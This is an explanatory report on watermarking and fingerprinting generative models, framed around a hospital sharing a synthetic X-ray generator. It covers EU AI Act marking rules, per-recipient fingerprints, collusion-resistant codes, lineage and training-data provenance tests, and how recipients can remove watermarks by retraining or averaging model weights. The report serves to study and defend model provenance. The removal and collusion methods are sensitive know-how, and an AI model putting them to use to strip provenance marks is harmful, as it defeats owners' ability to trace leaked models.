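A voluntary code of practice offers a more detailed way to comply. Its first draft called for developers of downloadable models to encode marks in the weights during training (Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025)). The final code, published on 10 June 2026, encourages marking at the model level but doesn't require it (Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026)). A system provider may rely on the model developer's built-in mark but remains responsible for complying with the law (Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*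 (2026)). The company might therefore ask the hospital for a marked generator even though the hospital has no duty to provide one.

Model developers can sign the code's section for providers. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to that section, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which all release model weights. A system provider that doesn't sign has to show regulators that its own measures are adequate.

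The Act only requires a mark showing that AI generated or altered the content. Unlike California's compulsory disclosure, this mark need not identify the generator. Neither has to identify which recipient made the image. Paul Weiss reports that the Commission hasn't found any single technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers need a combination, such as a watermark and a label in the file's metadata. A hospital that wants its own secret watermark would have to add it alongside these marks and test that all of them remain readable.

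## How can a leaked copy be traced to one recipient?

If the hospital gives its generator to three companies, it has to put a different watermark message in each copy and keep a private record of who received which to trace a leak. The same watermark in every copy wouldn't show which company leaked one. A watermark that differs between recipients is called a fingerprint. A hospital that shares only images can fingerprint them by marking each company's batch differently.

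In January 2024, someone posted a language model called miqu on Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an older model. He did not say whether the watermark had helped identify the customer.

### Making a different copy for each recipient

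An owner with a few recipients can repeat an ordinary watermarking method with a different message for each copy. Stable Signature takes about a minute per copy, so even 1,000 copies would take about 17 hours. In *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues set out to train once and then produce as many different copies as necessary. The main alternative at the time was to mark the training images and retrain the generator, which took three to five days per copy.

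Their method works on the generator's filters, the small grids of weights that it applies across an image to build up shapes and textures. A network called the fingerprint encoder turns a string of 128 bits into a list of scaling factors, and each factor multiplies one channel of a filter:

W̃(i, j, k) = s(k) · W(i, j, k)

W is the original filter, i and j give the position in the grid, k is the channel, and s(k) is the factor for that channel. Two recipients with different fingerprints therefore get slightly different weights throughout the network.

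The encoder, the generator and a fingerprint decoder all train together, against the usual GAN discriminator. They try to reduce

L_adv + L_z + 2 · L_c + 2 · L_const

- L_adv is the ordinary GAN loss, which keeps the images realistic.
- L_z is the decoder's error when it tries to recover the random input z from the image. It encourages variety, because the decoder can't recover z if many inputs produce the same picture.
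- L_c is the decoder's error in reading the 128 bits.
- L_const is the difference between two images made from the same z with different fingerprints. Keeping it small stops the fingerprint from changing what the image shows.

Training draws a new random fingerprint at every step. The decoder needs this variety to read fingerprints it hasn't seen before. When Yu and colleagues trained with only 100 fingerprints, the decoder read those perfectly but got 54% of the bits right for new ones, barely better than guessing. With 10,000, it got 99% of the bits right for new ones.

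To make a copy for a new recipient, the owner picks 128 random bits, calculates the factors and multiplies them into the weights. This takes about five seconds. The recipient gets what looks like an ordinary generator, and the owner keeps the encoder and decoder.

The decoder read 99.1% of the bits correctly in generated faces, 99.3% in bedrooms and 99.6% in cats. The cost in image quality was modest but measurable. Yu and colleagues measured it with FID, short for Fréchet Inception distance. To calculate it, an image-recognition network converts every real and generated image into a list of features. The mean μ and covariance Σ of those features summarise each set, and the score is the distance between the two summaries:

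FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is 0 when the two summaries are identical. Fingerprinting raised FID from 9.37 to 11.50 for faces, from 19.24 to 20.50 for bedrooms and from 31.01 to 33.94 for cats.

Adding more bits makes the fingerprints easier to tell apart but harder to read. Yu and colleagues tried lengths from 32 to 512 bits and chose 128 because it left the widest gap between the decoder's accuracy and the largest overlap they found among a million random fingerprints. Nie, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Image Generative Models using Latent Fingerprints*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically for a different method that slightly shifts the generator's internal description of each image. In their analysis, a longer fingerprint increases the worst-case reading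 error and raises the upper limit on the loss of image quality.

### Checking one recipient or searching all of them

If the hospital already suspects one company, it can compare the bits in a suspicious image with that company's fingerprint alone. Otherwise, it has to compare them with every fingerprint it has issued. Checking more fingerprints makes a chance match more likely, so the search needs a stricter matching threshold.

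Suppose q is the probability that an unrelated fingerprint reaches the threshold, which the binomial formula for matching bits gives. With N recipients, the chance that at least one of them matches by accident is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ N · q

With 1,000 recipients, keeping the chance of accusing any innocent recipient below one in a million requires q, the chance that an unrelated fingerprint passes the matching threshold, to be below one in a billion. For a 128-bit fingerprint, a threshold of 97 matching bits is not quite enough, because an unrelated fingerprint would match that many about twice in a billion comparisons. A threshold of 98 lowers q to about 0.65 in a billion, so the chance of accusing any innocent recipient is about 1 in 1.5 million.

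| Fingerprint length | Matches needed to check one recipient | Matches needed to search 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 41 (85%) | 44 (92%) |
| 128 bits | 92 (72%) | 98 (77%) |

The table uses the same one-in-a-million limit throughout. A longer fingerprint tolerates much more damage. A search with 128 bits still works if cropping or compression has spoiled 30 of them, while a search with 48 bits works only if no more than four are spoiled.

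Yu and colleagues suggested requiring 121 of the 128 bits to match. That is far stricter than a hospital with 1,000 recipients needs, and it would miss many edited images. They also counted the fingerprint as surviving an edit if the decoder could still read 75% of the bits, or 96. That is enough to check a claim against one company but slightly too few to search across all 1,000 recipients.

The hospital has to decide before it sees the scores whether it is testing one suspected company or searching all 1,000 fingerprints. If it searches them all, picks the best match and then reports the odds as though it had suspected that company from the start, it will make the evidence look 1,000 times stronger than it is. As with a single watermark, the risk of a false accusation grows as more images are checked. At a threshold of 98, searching 10,000 unrelated images carries a risk of about 0.6%.

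Fernandez and colleagues tested the search by making 1,000 copies of a diffusion model with 48-bit fingerprints and generating 100 images from each. They never identified the wrong recipient. Extrapolating to 100,000 recipients, they estimated that 98% of unmodified images would be traced correctly. The estimate fell to 40% for cropped, brightened and compressed images, but the chance of tracing at least one of three such images was about 80%.

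A small test can make false matches look rarer than they are. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the threshold at 41 of 48 bits while increasing the number of recipients to 10,000. They found almost no false matches among 1,000 unmarked images. By the formula above, about 3 in 1,000 unmarked images would match a recipient, but a test of 1,000 images can't reliably distinguish that rate from zero. An owner with that many recipients should require more matching bits.

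### When recipients combine their copies

Two recipients can hide who leaked the generator by mixing their copies, which is called collusion. The easiest way is to average each weight in one copy with the corresponding weight in the other, which takes no training. The result is usually a working generator, because both copies began as the same model and differ only slightly.

Combining the weights of two copies partly scrambles the fingerprint. Fernandez and colleagues found that the mixture kept the bits on which the two copies agreed and produced random bits where they differed. They saw the same effect when colluders combined images instead of weights. *AquaLoRA* (2024) confirmed the pattern for another method. The decoder read a 1 about 97% of the time where both copies had a 1, about 4% of the time where both had a 0, and close to half the time where they differed.

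Two random fingerprints agree on about half their bits. The mixture keeps the shared bits and matches each colluder on about half of the others, so it matches each colluder on about 75% of bits. Fei and colleagues measured almost exactly this for several existing methods, with no meaningful loss of image quality. Even when they checked the mixture against a recipient who had taken part, they recognised only 41% to 53% of its images at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. With ten colluders, the share of matching bits fell to between 61% and 64%.

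Mixing copies can also cast suspicion on an innocent recipient. With 48-bit fingerprints, a mixture of two copies matches each colluder on about 36 bits. Among 1,000 recipients, the closest innocent one would typically match about 35, and there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one matches 36 or more. A hospital that accused the closest match could easily pick the wrong company. The strict threshold of 44 matching bits protects innocent recipients, but it would usually fail to identify either colluder.

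### Codes that can survive mixing

The colluders can't easily change the bits they have in common, because they can't tell from their copies where those bits are. Researchers call this the *marking assumption*. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) defines it to mean that wherever all the colluders have the same bit, the leaked copy must have it too. An owner can therefore choose fingerprints whose shared bits identify the colluders.

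The best-known method is the Tardos code, named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos. It works as follows:

1. For each position in the fingerprint, the owner secretly draws a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each recipient gets a 1 at that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a leaked image turns up, the owner reads its bits and gives every recipient a score at each position.
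4. The owner adds up the scores and accuses anyone whose total is above a threshold.

The scores give more weight to unusual agreements. Let p be the fraction of recipients who have a 1. If the image has a 1, a recipient with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) and a recipient with a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). If the image has a 0, the signs reverse, so the recipient with a 1 loses and the recipient with a 0 gains. When p is 0.9, sharing a 1 with the leaked image adds only 0.33, while sharing a 0 adds 3.

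An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel on average, so their total over ℓ positions is typically within about √ℓ of zero. The colluders' combined total grows by about 2/π per position no matter how they mix their copies, so each of c colluders averages about 2ℓ/(πc). For this average to exceed √ℓ by a fixed multiple, ℓ has to grow with c², so doubling the number of colluders requires a fingerprint four times as long. The length of an earlier code by Boneh and Shaw grew with c⁴, and Tardos proved that no code can do better than c², according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019).

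Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, give the length of Tardos's original code as

ℓ = 100 · c² · ⌈ln(n/ε)⌉

where n is the number of recipients, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For two colluders, 1,000 recipients and a one-in-a-million chance, this is 100 × 4 × 21 = 8,400 bits, about 66 times the 128 bits that Yu's group used.

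Later work shortened the code. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues estimated in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that about a fifth of the original length is enough for typical error rates. Laarhoven and de Weger proved that the constant can be lowered from 100 to 23.79, which gives about 1,972 bits. If the hospital can accept a 50% chance of catching neither colluder, the constant drops to 10.89 and the length to about 903 bits, which is still about seven times 128 bits. Testing more images doesn't solve this, because every image from the leaked copy carries the same short fingerprint.

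A code can be much shorter if it only has to withstand a few colluders. Nuida's code for up to three colluders needs 135 bits for 100 recipients, with an error rate of 0.9%. His formula gives about 285 bits for 1,000 recipients and a one-in-a-million error rate. This may suit a hospital better than a Tardos code, since a large conspiracy is unlikely when every recipient has signed a contract and has something to lose. But the guarantee assumes the decoder reads all the shared bits correctly, so the hospital would need extra bits to allow for reading errors.

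With only three recipients, the hospital could design the fingerprints by hand. It could secretly divide 126 positions into three scattered groups of 42. In the first group, companies A and B would have the same bits and C the opposite ones. In the second, A and C would match and B would differ, and in the third, B and C would match and A would differ. If A and B averaged their copies, the first group's bits would stay the same and those in the other two would become random, which would implicate A and B and clear C.

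### Copies that spoil when mixed

Fei and colleagues published a method in June 2026 that tries to make the colluders' mixture useless. They argue that current image fingerprints may be too short for codes like Tardos's, and that such codes help only after the colluders have made a working generator.

It relies on the fact that very different weights can produce the same output. Suppose part of a network multiplies a signal by 2 and then by 3. Another copy could multiply it by −2 and then by −3, and both would give six times the original signal. But averaging the two copies' weights gives 0 and 0, so the signal disappears.

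Fei and colleagues add a small module to the final network of a diffusion model, the one that turns the compressed image into pixels. The module's settings carry a 48-bit fingerprint. Before sending out a copy, the owner uses a secret key for that recipient to shuffle the module's channels, rescale them and flip some of their signs. A matching change elsewhere in the module cancels each of these changes, so the copy produces the same images as before.

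Mixing two copies breaks these cancellations. When two Stable Diffusion copies were mixed, the FID of the generated images rose from about 23 to 79, and even a mixture with 10% of the second copy was badly degraded. The colluders did no better by picking each weight at random from the two copies or by always taking the larger weight. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports a similar effect for a scheme in which each recipient's copy responds to a different watermark signal.

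This defence is useful against careless colluders, but it doesn't restore the fingerprint, which still matches each colluder on only about 75% of the bits. If they publish the spoiled mixture anyway, the hospital may not be able to tell who made it. The method also works only when colluders mix weights. Two companies could instead each generate images from their own intact copy and combine the images, which Fernandez's group found would also scramble the fingerprint.

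A more capable colluder might undo the shuffling first. Both copies started with the same filters, so the colluder could look for filters whose weights are proportional to each other, or compare how the two copies respond to the same image. Researchers already use this kind of matching to merge separately trained networks. Fei and colleagues calculate that there are too many combinations for someone to guess how the two copies' channels line up, but matching may make guessing unnecessary. The experiments used everyday pictures and did not include such an attack. The hospital should therefore treat the method as an extra obstacle and still choose its fingerprints with collusion in mind.

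### Was a suspect model made from the shared weights?

Sometimes the hospital finds a suspicious model instead of a suspicious image, such as a start-up's online X-ray generator that works remarkably like the hospital's own. A lineage test checks whether one model was derived from another's weights, for example by fine-tuning. If the generator carries a fingerprint, the hospital can request some images and read the fingerprint's bits from them. Fei and colleagues found that more than 90% of the bits in their method remained readable after 10,000 steps of further training. Other tests are useful if the fingerprint has become unreadable or the hospital never added one.

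| Lineage test | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|
| Trigger responses | Permission to choose inputs and see the outputs |
| Comparison of weights | The full set of weights |
| Statistical tests on outputs | A large number of outputs, and sometimes the probabilities behind them |

A trigger is a secret input that the owner has trained the model to respond to in an unusual way. For instance, an image generator might draw a particular symbol when someone enters a meaningless phrase. The owner should have many triggers, because whoever runs the suspect model may notice one and block it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 triggers into a language model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful, and the triggers persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. With that many, an owner can also build a different set into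 each recipient's copy. But the hospital's GAN takes only random numbers as input, so if the start-up's server chooses those numbers, the hospital cannot enter a trigger.

Comparing weights can give stronger evidence. The order of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary, so if two models began from different random weights, unit 50 in one should be no more similar to unit 50 in the other than to any other unit. A test can measure how well the units match in their actual order, then shuffle one model's units thousands of times to see how often a random order matches as well. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used this approach in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) to test all 210 pairs of 21 public language models, and correctly identified every related pair.

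A thief could defeat the simplest version by shuffling the units, much as Fei's method does to protect each copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that first matches the units by comparing their activity. It doesn't provide an exact error rate, but it still detected related models after such changes. Getting the weights is harder. A start-up that offers only hosted access has no reason to hand them over, so the hospital might need a court order.

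Statistical tests on outputs avoid this problem. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether a suspect model continued text in the same way as its supposed parent more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, the test detected 80% to 90% of the derived ones, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. That is accurate enough to decide which models to investigate, but the hospital shouldn't rely on the test alone, because 5% to 10% of the flagged models were not derived.

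Another test uses the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a model fine-tuned from the original inherits this pattern. If the owner shuffled the data randomly and kept a record of the order, an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned models this way in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was at most around one in 100 million. The test requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to particular texts, which many online services don't reveal.

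These results all come from language models, so the hospital would have to test an equivalent method on X-ray generators before relying on it. It could fine-tune several copies of its own generator, train unrelated ones on other hospitals' scans, and measure how often the method confuses the two groups.

People have also recognised copied models from much simpler evidence. In May 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that its code and structure closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The MiniCPM developers had used unpublished scans to train their model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and made the same mistakes. It also behaved much like a version of MiniCPM with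 small random changes to the weights. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised, and the team withdrew the model. The bamboo characters had worked as an accidental trigger, but they could show only where the weights came from, not who had passed them on, because anyone could download MiniCPM.

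## Can the owner show that another model was trained on the outputs?

Suppose the company launches a second product, a classifier that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. The hospital suspects that the company trained it on the synthetic X-rays meant for LN-1. The hospital can't check those X-rays for its watermark, because they never left the company and the classifier returns only a number. A lineage test on the weights wouldn't help either, because the classifier contains none of the generator's weights.

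In *Training Data Provenance Verification*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) consider the training of a non-generative model on the outputs harder to detect than theft of the images or the training of a second generator, because a non-generative model produces no images to compare. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to watermark the outputs and look for a trace of the watermark in the suspect model. The other is to compare the suspect model with one that the owner has trained on the generator's outputs, which requires no watermark.

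### Traces of a watermark in language models

A watermark is *radioactive* if models trained on marked data pick up a measurable trace of it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, developed a test for this using green-list watermarks, in which a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which next tokens are green. A model trained on marked text learns to favour some of the same tokens slightly. The owner tests for this as follows:

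1. Prompt the suspect model with text similar to what it probably trained on.
2. Score only the places where the preceding tokens often occur in the owner's marked text, because the suspect can't have learned the green list anywhere else.
3. Count each combination of tokens once, and ignore combinations whose preceding tokens appeared in the prompt.
4. Compare the number of green tokens with what chance would produce.

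If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, the chance that an innocent model produces s or more green tokens out of N is

P(S ≥ s) = Σ C(N, i) · γ^i · (1 − γ)^(N − i), summed over i from s to N

Sander and colleagues set γ to 0.25 and scored 225,000 tokens in their tests with full access to the model. With that many tokens, a green share of 25.4% rather than 25% would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 tests. The third step is essential because without it, when the testers could see only the models' text, the formula put the average odds of a chance result below 1 in 10^30 even for models that had not been trained on the outputs.

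In the main experiment, one Llama model generated 100,000 instructions with answers, and an older Llama model was then trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked examples. The table gives the share of marked data at which the test reached odds of 1 in 100,000 or better.

| Access to the suspect model | Owner kept the outputs it gave the suspect | Owner has no such record |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, including token probabilities | 1% | 5% |
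| Generated text only | 1% | About 10% |

An owner that runs its generator on its own server can keep a copy of every output, but one that gives away the weights can't. Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the watermark's green list. In a test where all the training text was marked, the chance of a result at least as strong from a model not trained on marked text was about 1 in 10^44 with one preceding token and about 1 in 25 with four.

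Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found that this test also loses most of its power when the original model chooses its words very predictably. Their alternative starts with a small language model that has no watermark. They calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely, then do the same for text marked with the real key and with decoy keys that the owner never used. After removing the changes that unmarked models have in common, they rank the keys by how well they match the suspect:

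p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000. In an experiment on 1,200 models trained on marked solutions to maths problems, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the models when the watermark used one preceding token, compared with 29% for the older test. With three preceding tokens, it detected 45%, compared with 1.3% for the older test.

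### Why image generators often lose the trace

Early results for images were encouraging. Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, added a faint pattern to one category of small pictures and trained a diffusion model on the whole set. They then generated 12,800 pictures and, using a chi-squared test, found the pattern in that category more often than chance would explain. This was true even when only 1% of the training pictures had the pattern, although at that share they couldn't detect the faintest version.

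That model worked directly on pixels. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, work on compressed images, and Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* that these models do not pass the watermark on to their outputs. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images marked with three methods, including Stable Signature. The detector recognised all the training images but only 1% of the new model's outputs, which is no better than chance at the 1% false positive rate they used. Even training on a single marked image for 800 rounds did not carry the mark over. The marks survived compression but disappeared as the model learned to remove noise from the compressed images.

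A company that trained a successor generator could therefore erase the hospital's watermark without trying, just by choosing a popular type of model.

Newer watermarks are designed to carry over to models trained on the marked outputs. Meintz and colleagues designed one for autoregressive image models, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens, as a language model builds text. They detected the mark in 29% to 38% of images from successors of the same type, but it didn't transfer to other types. *BitMark* (2025) reports a detection rate of 96.9% after Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on its marked images, and attributes this to small changes in the coarse and fine features of each picture.

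*HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes the same small change to the content of every image instead of hiding a pattern in its pixels. On faces, this might slightly alter a person's age or make-up. After a pixel-based diffusion model had trained on the marked faces, the decoder correctly classified 98.6% of images as marked or unmarked. It read 95% of the bits in an 8-bit message but only 69% in a 32-bit message, so the mark has limited room for fingerprints. Reliable detection needed only 1,000 marked images, but the decoder wrongly flagged about 6% of images from a model trained on the same faces without the mark. The scheme may need further training to work with latent diffusion models. Changing apparent age is harmless in a portrait, but a similar change to an X-ray might alter the size of the heart or the texture of the lungs, which the nodule detector needs to learn correctly.

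### Marking images to leave a trace in a classifier

A pneumonia classifier has no reason to learn an ordinary watermark, because a mark present in every X-ray doesn't help to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, who introduced the term, deal with this by giving each category of image its own mark. A neural network turns an image into a list of d features. For each category, the owner picks a random direction u in this list and slightly alters the pixels to move the features in that direction. A classifier trained on the images recognises the category using a list of weights w, which tilts towards u. The owner measures the tilt as

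c(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ · ‖w‖)

For a classifier not trained on marked data, c has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the owner can calculate how unlikely the observed tilt would be without such training. The owner then combines the results from all the categories.

Sablayrolles and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With access to the classifier's weights, they could detect training on marked photographs when 1% of the photographs were marked, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false positive. Without the weights, they checked whether the classifier made smaller errors on marked photographs than on unmarked ones, which required about 20% of the training data to be marked. They could also train a second classifier to imitate the first one's probabilities and then examine the second one's weights, which worked when at least 2%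 of the data was marked.

The hospital would have a harder time than these results suggest. It would mark the X-rays according to whether they show a nodule, but the company would relabel them for pneumonia, so the marks might no longer match the categories. They would still partly match if the company used mostly nodule-free X-rays as its healthy examples. A classifier with two categories also provides far fewer results to combine than one with 1,000. And if the hospital marked every X-ray, LN-1 might learn to recognise the mark instead of the nodule and then fail on real scans. Sablayrolles and colleagues found little loss of accuracy when they marked less than 10% of the data.

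*HoneyImage* (2025) alters only a few images, chosen because they are hard to classify, so most of the hospital's X-rays would stay unchanged. The owner later measures the suspect model's error on the altered images to infer whether it trained on them.

### A test without a watermark

The method from Xie and colleagues, called TrainProVe, works even if the owner never marked anything. It assumes that two classifiers trained on images from the same generator will do about equally well on new images from that generator. The owner follows four steps:

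1. Generate a training set and a separate test set with the same categories as the suspect classifier.
2. Train a reference classifier on the training set.
3. Run both classifiers on the test set in batches and record their accuracy on each batch.
4. Use a one-sided Grubbs test, a standard test for outliers, to decide whether the suspect does unusually badly.

The test calculates

G = (m_ref − m_sus) / s_ref

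where m_ref and m_sus are the two average accuracies and s_ref is the standard deviation of the reference classifier's accuracy across batches. If G is above a critical value, the owner concludes that the suspect trained on something else. Otherwise, the owner concludes that it used the generator's images. With 40 batches and the 5% significance level that Xie and colleagues chose, the critical value is about 2.87. If the reference classifier averaged 90% and varied by 3 points between batches, the owner would accuse any suspect that averaged about 81.4% or more.

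The test effectively puts the burden of proof on the accused developer. The 5% level limits how often the test clears a classifier that performs like the reference one, but it doesn't limit false accusations. A company that trained an excellent pneumonia classifier on real scans from many hospitals could fail the test because its classifier performed too well.

For each combination of four text-to-image generators and three photograph collections, Xie and colleagues trained 64 suspect classifiers on images from the owner's generator and 256 on images from elsewhere. They then tested whether each suspect had been trained on the owner's images, using only the labels it returned. The test's average accuracy was 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, accuracy fell to 78.6%, below the 80% that would result from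 clearing every suspect.

The errors on ImageNet-100 varied by generator. When the owner's generator was Stable Diffusion, the test wrongly flagged 47 of the 64 classifiers trained on real photographs. With another generator, it flagged only 2 of 64 classifiers that had been trained on that generator's outputs. Small batches may explain some of the false positives. Xie and colleagues used 16 images per batch for ImageNet-100 and 128 for the tiny pictures. The accuracy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time varies by about 10 points between batches of 16 by chance, which makes it hard for a suspect classifier to score low enough to be cleared.

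*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the easier question of whether a model was trained on any synthetic data. With 200 queries, its method was right 86.8% of the time for text classifiers and 88.0% for summarisation models. A similar test for X-ray models might cast doubt on the company's claim that it used only real scans, but it wouldn't show whose generator made the synthetic ones.

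### Mixed, filtered and reworded data

Mixing in other data or training the model further usually weakens a watermark's trace. Sander and colleagues trained a model on data that was 10% marked, then trained it again on human-written text. The chance that a model not trained on marked data would produce the same result rose from about 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^8, which is still strong evidence. They expect rewording to weaken the trace too. For images, *Mendata* (2023) describes a way to purify marked training data so that the test from Sablayrolles and colleagues no longer gives a significant result.

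Chang and colleagues could still detect their trace after compressing the suspect model or training it further with reinforcement learning. Further training on unmarked text made the trace harder to find in the model's answers, but it remained easy to find in the weights.

In a test on CIFAR-10, TrainProVe correctly flagged all 64 suspect models when half of their training pictures were real. In a second test, it correctly flagged 57 of 64 models that had received further training on real photographs. The second result is weak evidence because that test used ImageNet-100 and Stable Diffusion, and with the same combination TrainProVe had wrongly flagged 47 of 64 classifiers trained on real photographs.

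### Testing the pneumonia classifier

Before relying on any of these methods, the hospital should test them on classifiers whose training data it knows. It could train some pneumonia classifiers on its synthetic X-rays, others on real scans, and others on images from a different generator. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), which proposes a watermark that distilled models inherit, reports no false detections among ten clean models, but notes that the true false positive rate could still be as high as 25.89% at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the hospital would need to test about 300 classifiers that were not trained on its synthetic X-rays and get no false detections.

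To use TrainProVe, the hospital would also need synthetic X-rays with and without pneumonia. If it had trained its generator only on patients under investigation for nodules, there might be too few pneumonia cases. Its radiologists would have to find and label suitable outputs, or it would have to train another generator, which would not be the one the company used.

Even a convincing match might have an innocent explanation. The company may have built the pneumonia classifier by fine-tuning LN-1, the detector it trained on the synthetic X-rays with permission. The draft agreement excludes the finished detector from the Materials, so the hospital would have to show that the company used the images again, unless it adds a clause about reusing LN-1.

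Without an audit right, the hospital might have to buy the product and submit X-rays one at a time. If the classifier returns only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the hospital can run TrainProVe but can't measure the small differences in error that the black-box watermark test needs. An auditor with access to the weights could detect marked data even if it made up a much smaller share of the training set.

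The hospital could also try comparing versions of the pneumonia classifier from before and after the company received the synthetic X-rays. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on language models. For each model, it measured how much better the later version predicted the outputs of four possible source models than the earlier version did. This identified the right source almost every time, whereas looking only at the later version was unreliable. The method required the models' token probabilities.

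The auditor might not need any of these tests if the company still has the training images. The auditor could run the ordinary watermark decoder on those images. If the hospital kept copies of what it sent, the auditor could also look for matching files.

The audit clause in the draft agreement covers only logs of how the company used the Materials, so it isn't broad enough to let the hospital check whether another model was trained on the outputs. The hospital should ask the company to keep the training images, data records, weights and earlier versions of every chest X-ray product it develops during the agreement and for a few years afterwards. The company will probably object to showing the hospital its other products, so an independent auditor could run the tests on the company's premises and report only the results. An affiliate or customer that never signed the agreement wouldn't have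 to keep these records or allow the tests, and the hospital would probably need a court order to examine its model.

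## Can a recipient remove or forge the marks, and what does a match prove?

A company that plans to break the agreement has a reason to remove the hospital's watermark first. How easily it can do this depends mainly on whether it has the model's weights or only the images. If the watermark survives, the hospital still has to show that nobody forged it and that the match proves a use the contract forbids.

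### Editing images or changing the weights

A company that has only the marked X-rays can try to remove the marks by cropping, compressing or redrawing every image. If it has the generator's weights, it can instead change the generator so that no image it makes afterwards has a readable mark.

Lukas and Kerschbaum compared these two attackers in a game:

1. The owner marks a generator with a random message.
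2. The attacker gets either the weights or permission to request images. In both cases, the attacker also gets a few real, unmarked images like those in the training set.
3. The attacker produces 50,000 images.
4. For each one, a coin toss decides whether the owner's detector sees the attacker's image or one from the unmarked generator.

The attacker does well if its images still look realistic and the detector often misclassifies them. The attacker must start with far fewer than 50,000 real images, because otherwise it could win by submitting those.

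The table gives the results for one face generator. The third column shows how many more message bits the detector read correctly than it would by guessing. Lukas and Kerschbaum treated a mark as removed when this number fell below about 5. A lower FID means better images.

| Attack | Access | Bits above chance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.1 | 5.4 |
| JPEG compression | Images | 42.1 | 8.7 |
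| Shrinking images and enlarging them with AI | Images | 32.9 | 11.5 |
| Adding a new watermark over the old one | Weights | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Retraining with 50 real images | Weights | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Retraining with 200 real images | Weights | 4.9 | 5.5 |

No attacker without the weights could remove the mark and keep the images good. An attacker with the weights and 200 real images, less than 0.3% of the original training set, removed it with almost no loss of image quality. Results for two other generators were similar, although the best of the three lost a little more quality, with its FID rising from 2.7 to 3.5.

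This is a problem for the hospital, because a company that develops nodule detectors will certainly have 200 real chest X-rays. Lukas and Kerschbaum concluded that watermarks of this kind are probably unsuitable for proving ownership of a generator that someone else holds. They suggested that a third party trusted by both sides could run the marked generator instead, and that it would not change the watermark or monitor users' requests.

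All three generators belonged to the same family of GANs, and the marks were added after the original training. Lukas and Kerschbaum left open whether a mark present from the start of training would be harder to remove. Newer marks, such as the fingerprint that Fei's group designed for diffusion models, seem to survive ordinary further training. But this doesn't overturn the earlier result, because someone who trains a model for another purpose isn't necessarily trying to remove the mark.

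### How quickly text watermarks fade

Text watermarks can fade even if nobody tries to remove them. The table shows how many marked texts the owner could still detect after ordinary fine-tuning, at a false positive rate of 1%. The "distilled green list" is the older method, which trains a model on text from a marked model. GaussMark makes small random changes to some of the model's weights and tests whether those changes make a text more likely.

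| Watermark | Model and further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark, from Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 300 steps on maths | 92% | 43% |
| OpenMark | Llama 3 8B, 1,500 steps on maths | 92% | 17% |
| Distilled green list | Llama 3 8B, 1,500 steps on maths | 83% | 8% |
| Secret experts, from te Lintelo and colleagues | OLMoE, 1,000 steps on web text | 95% | 60% |
| Distilled green list | OLMoE, 1,000 steps on web text | 90% | 17% |
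| GaussMark | OLMoE, 1,000 steps on web text | 88% | 39% |

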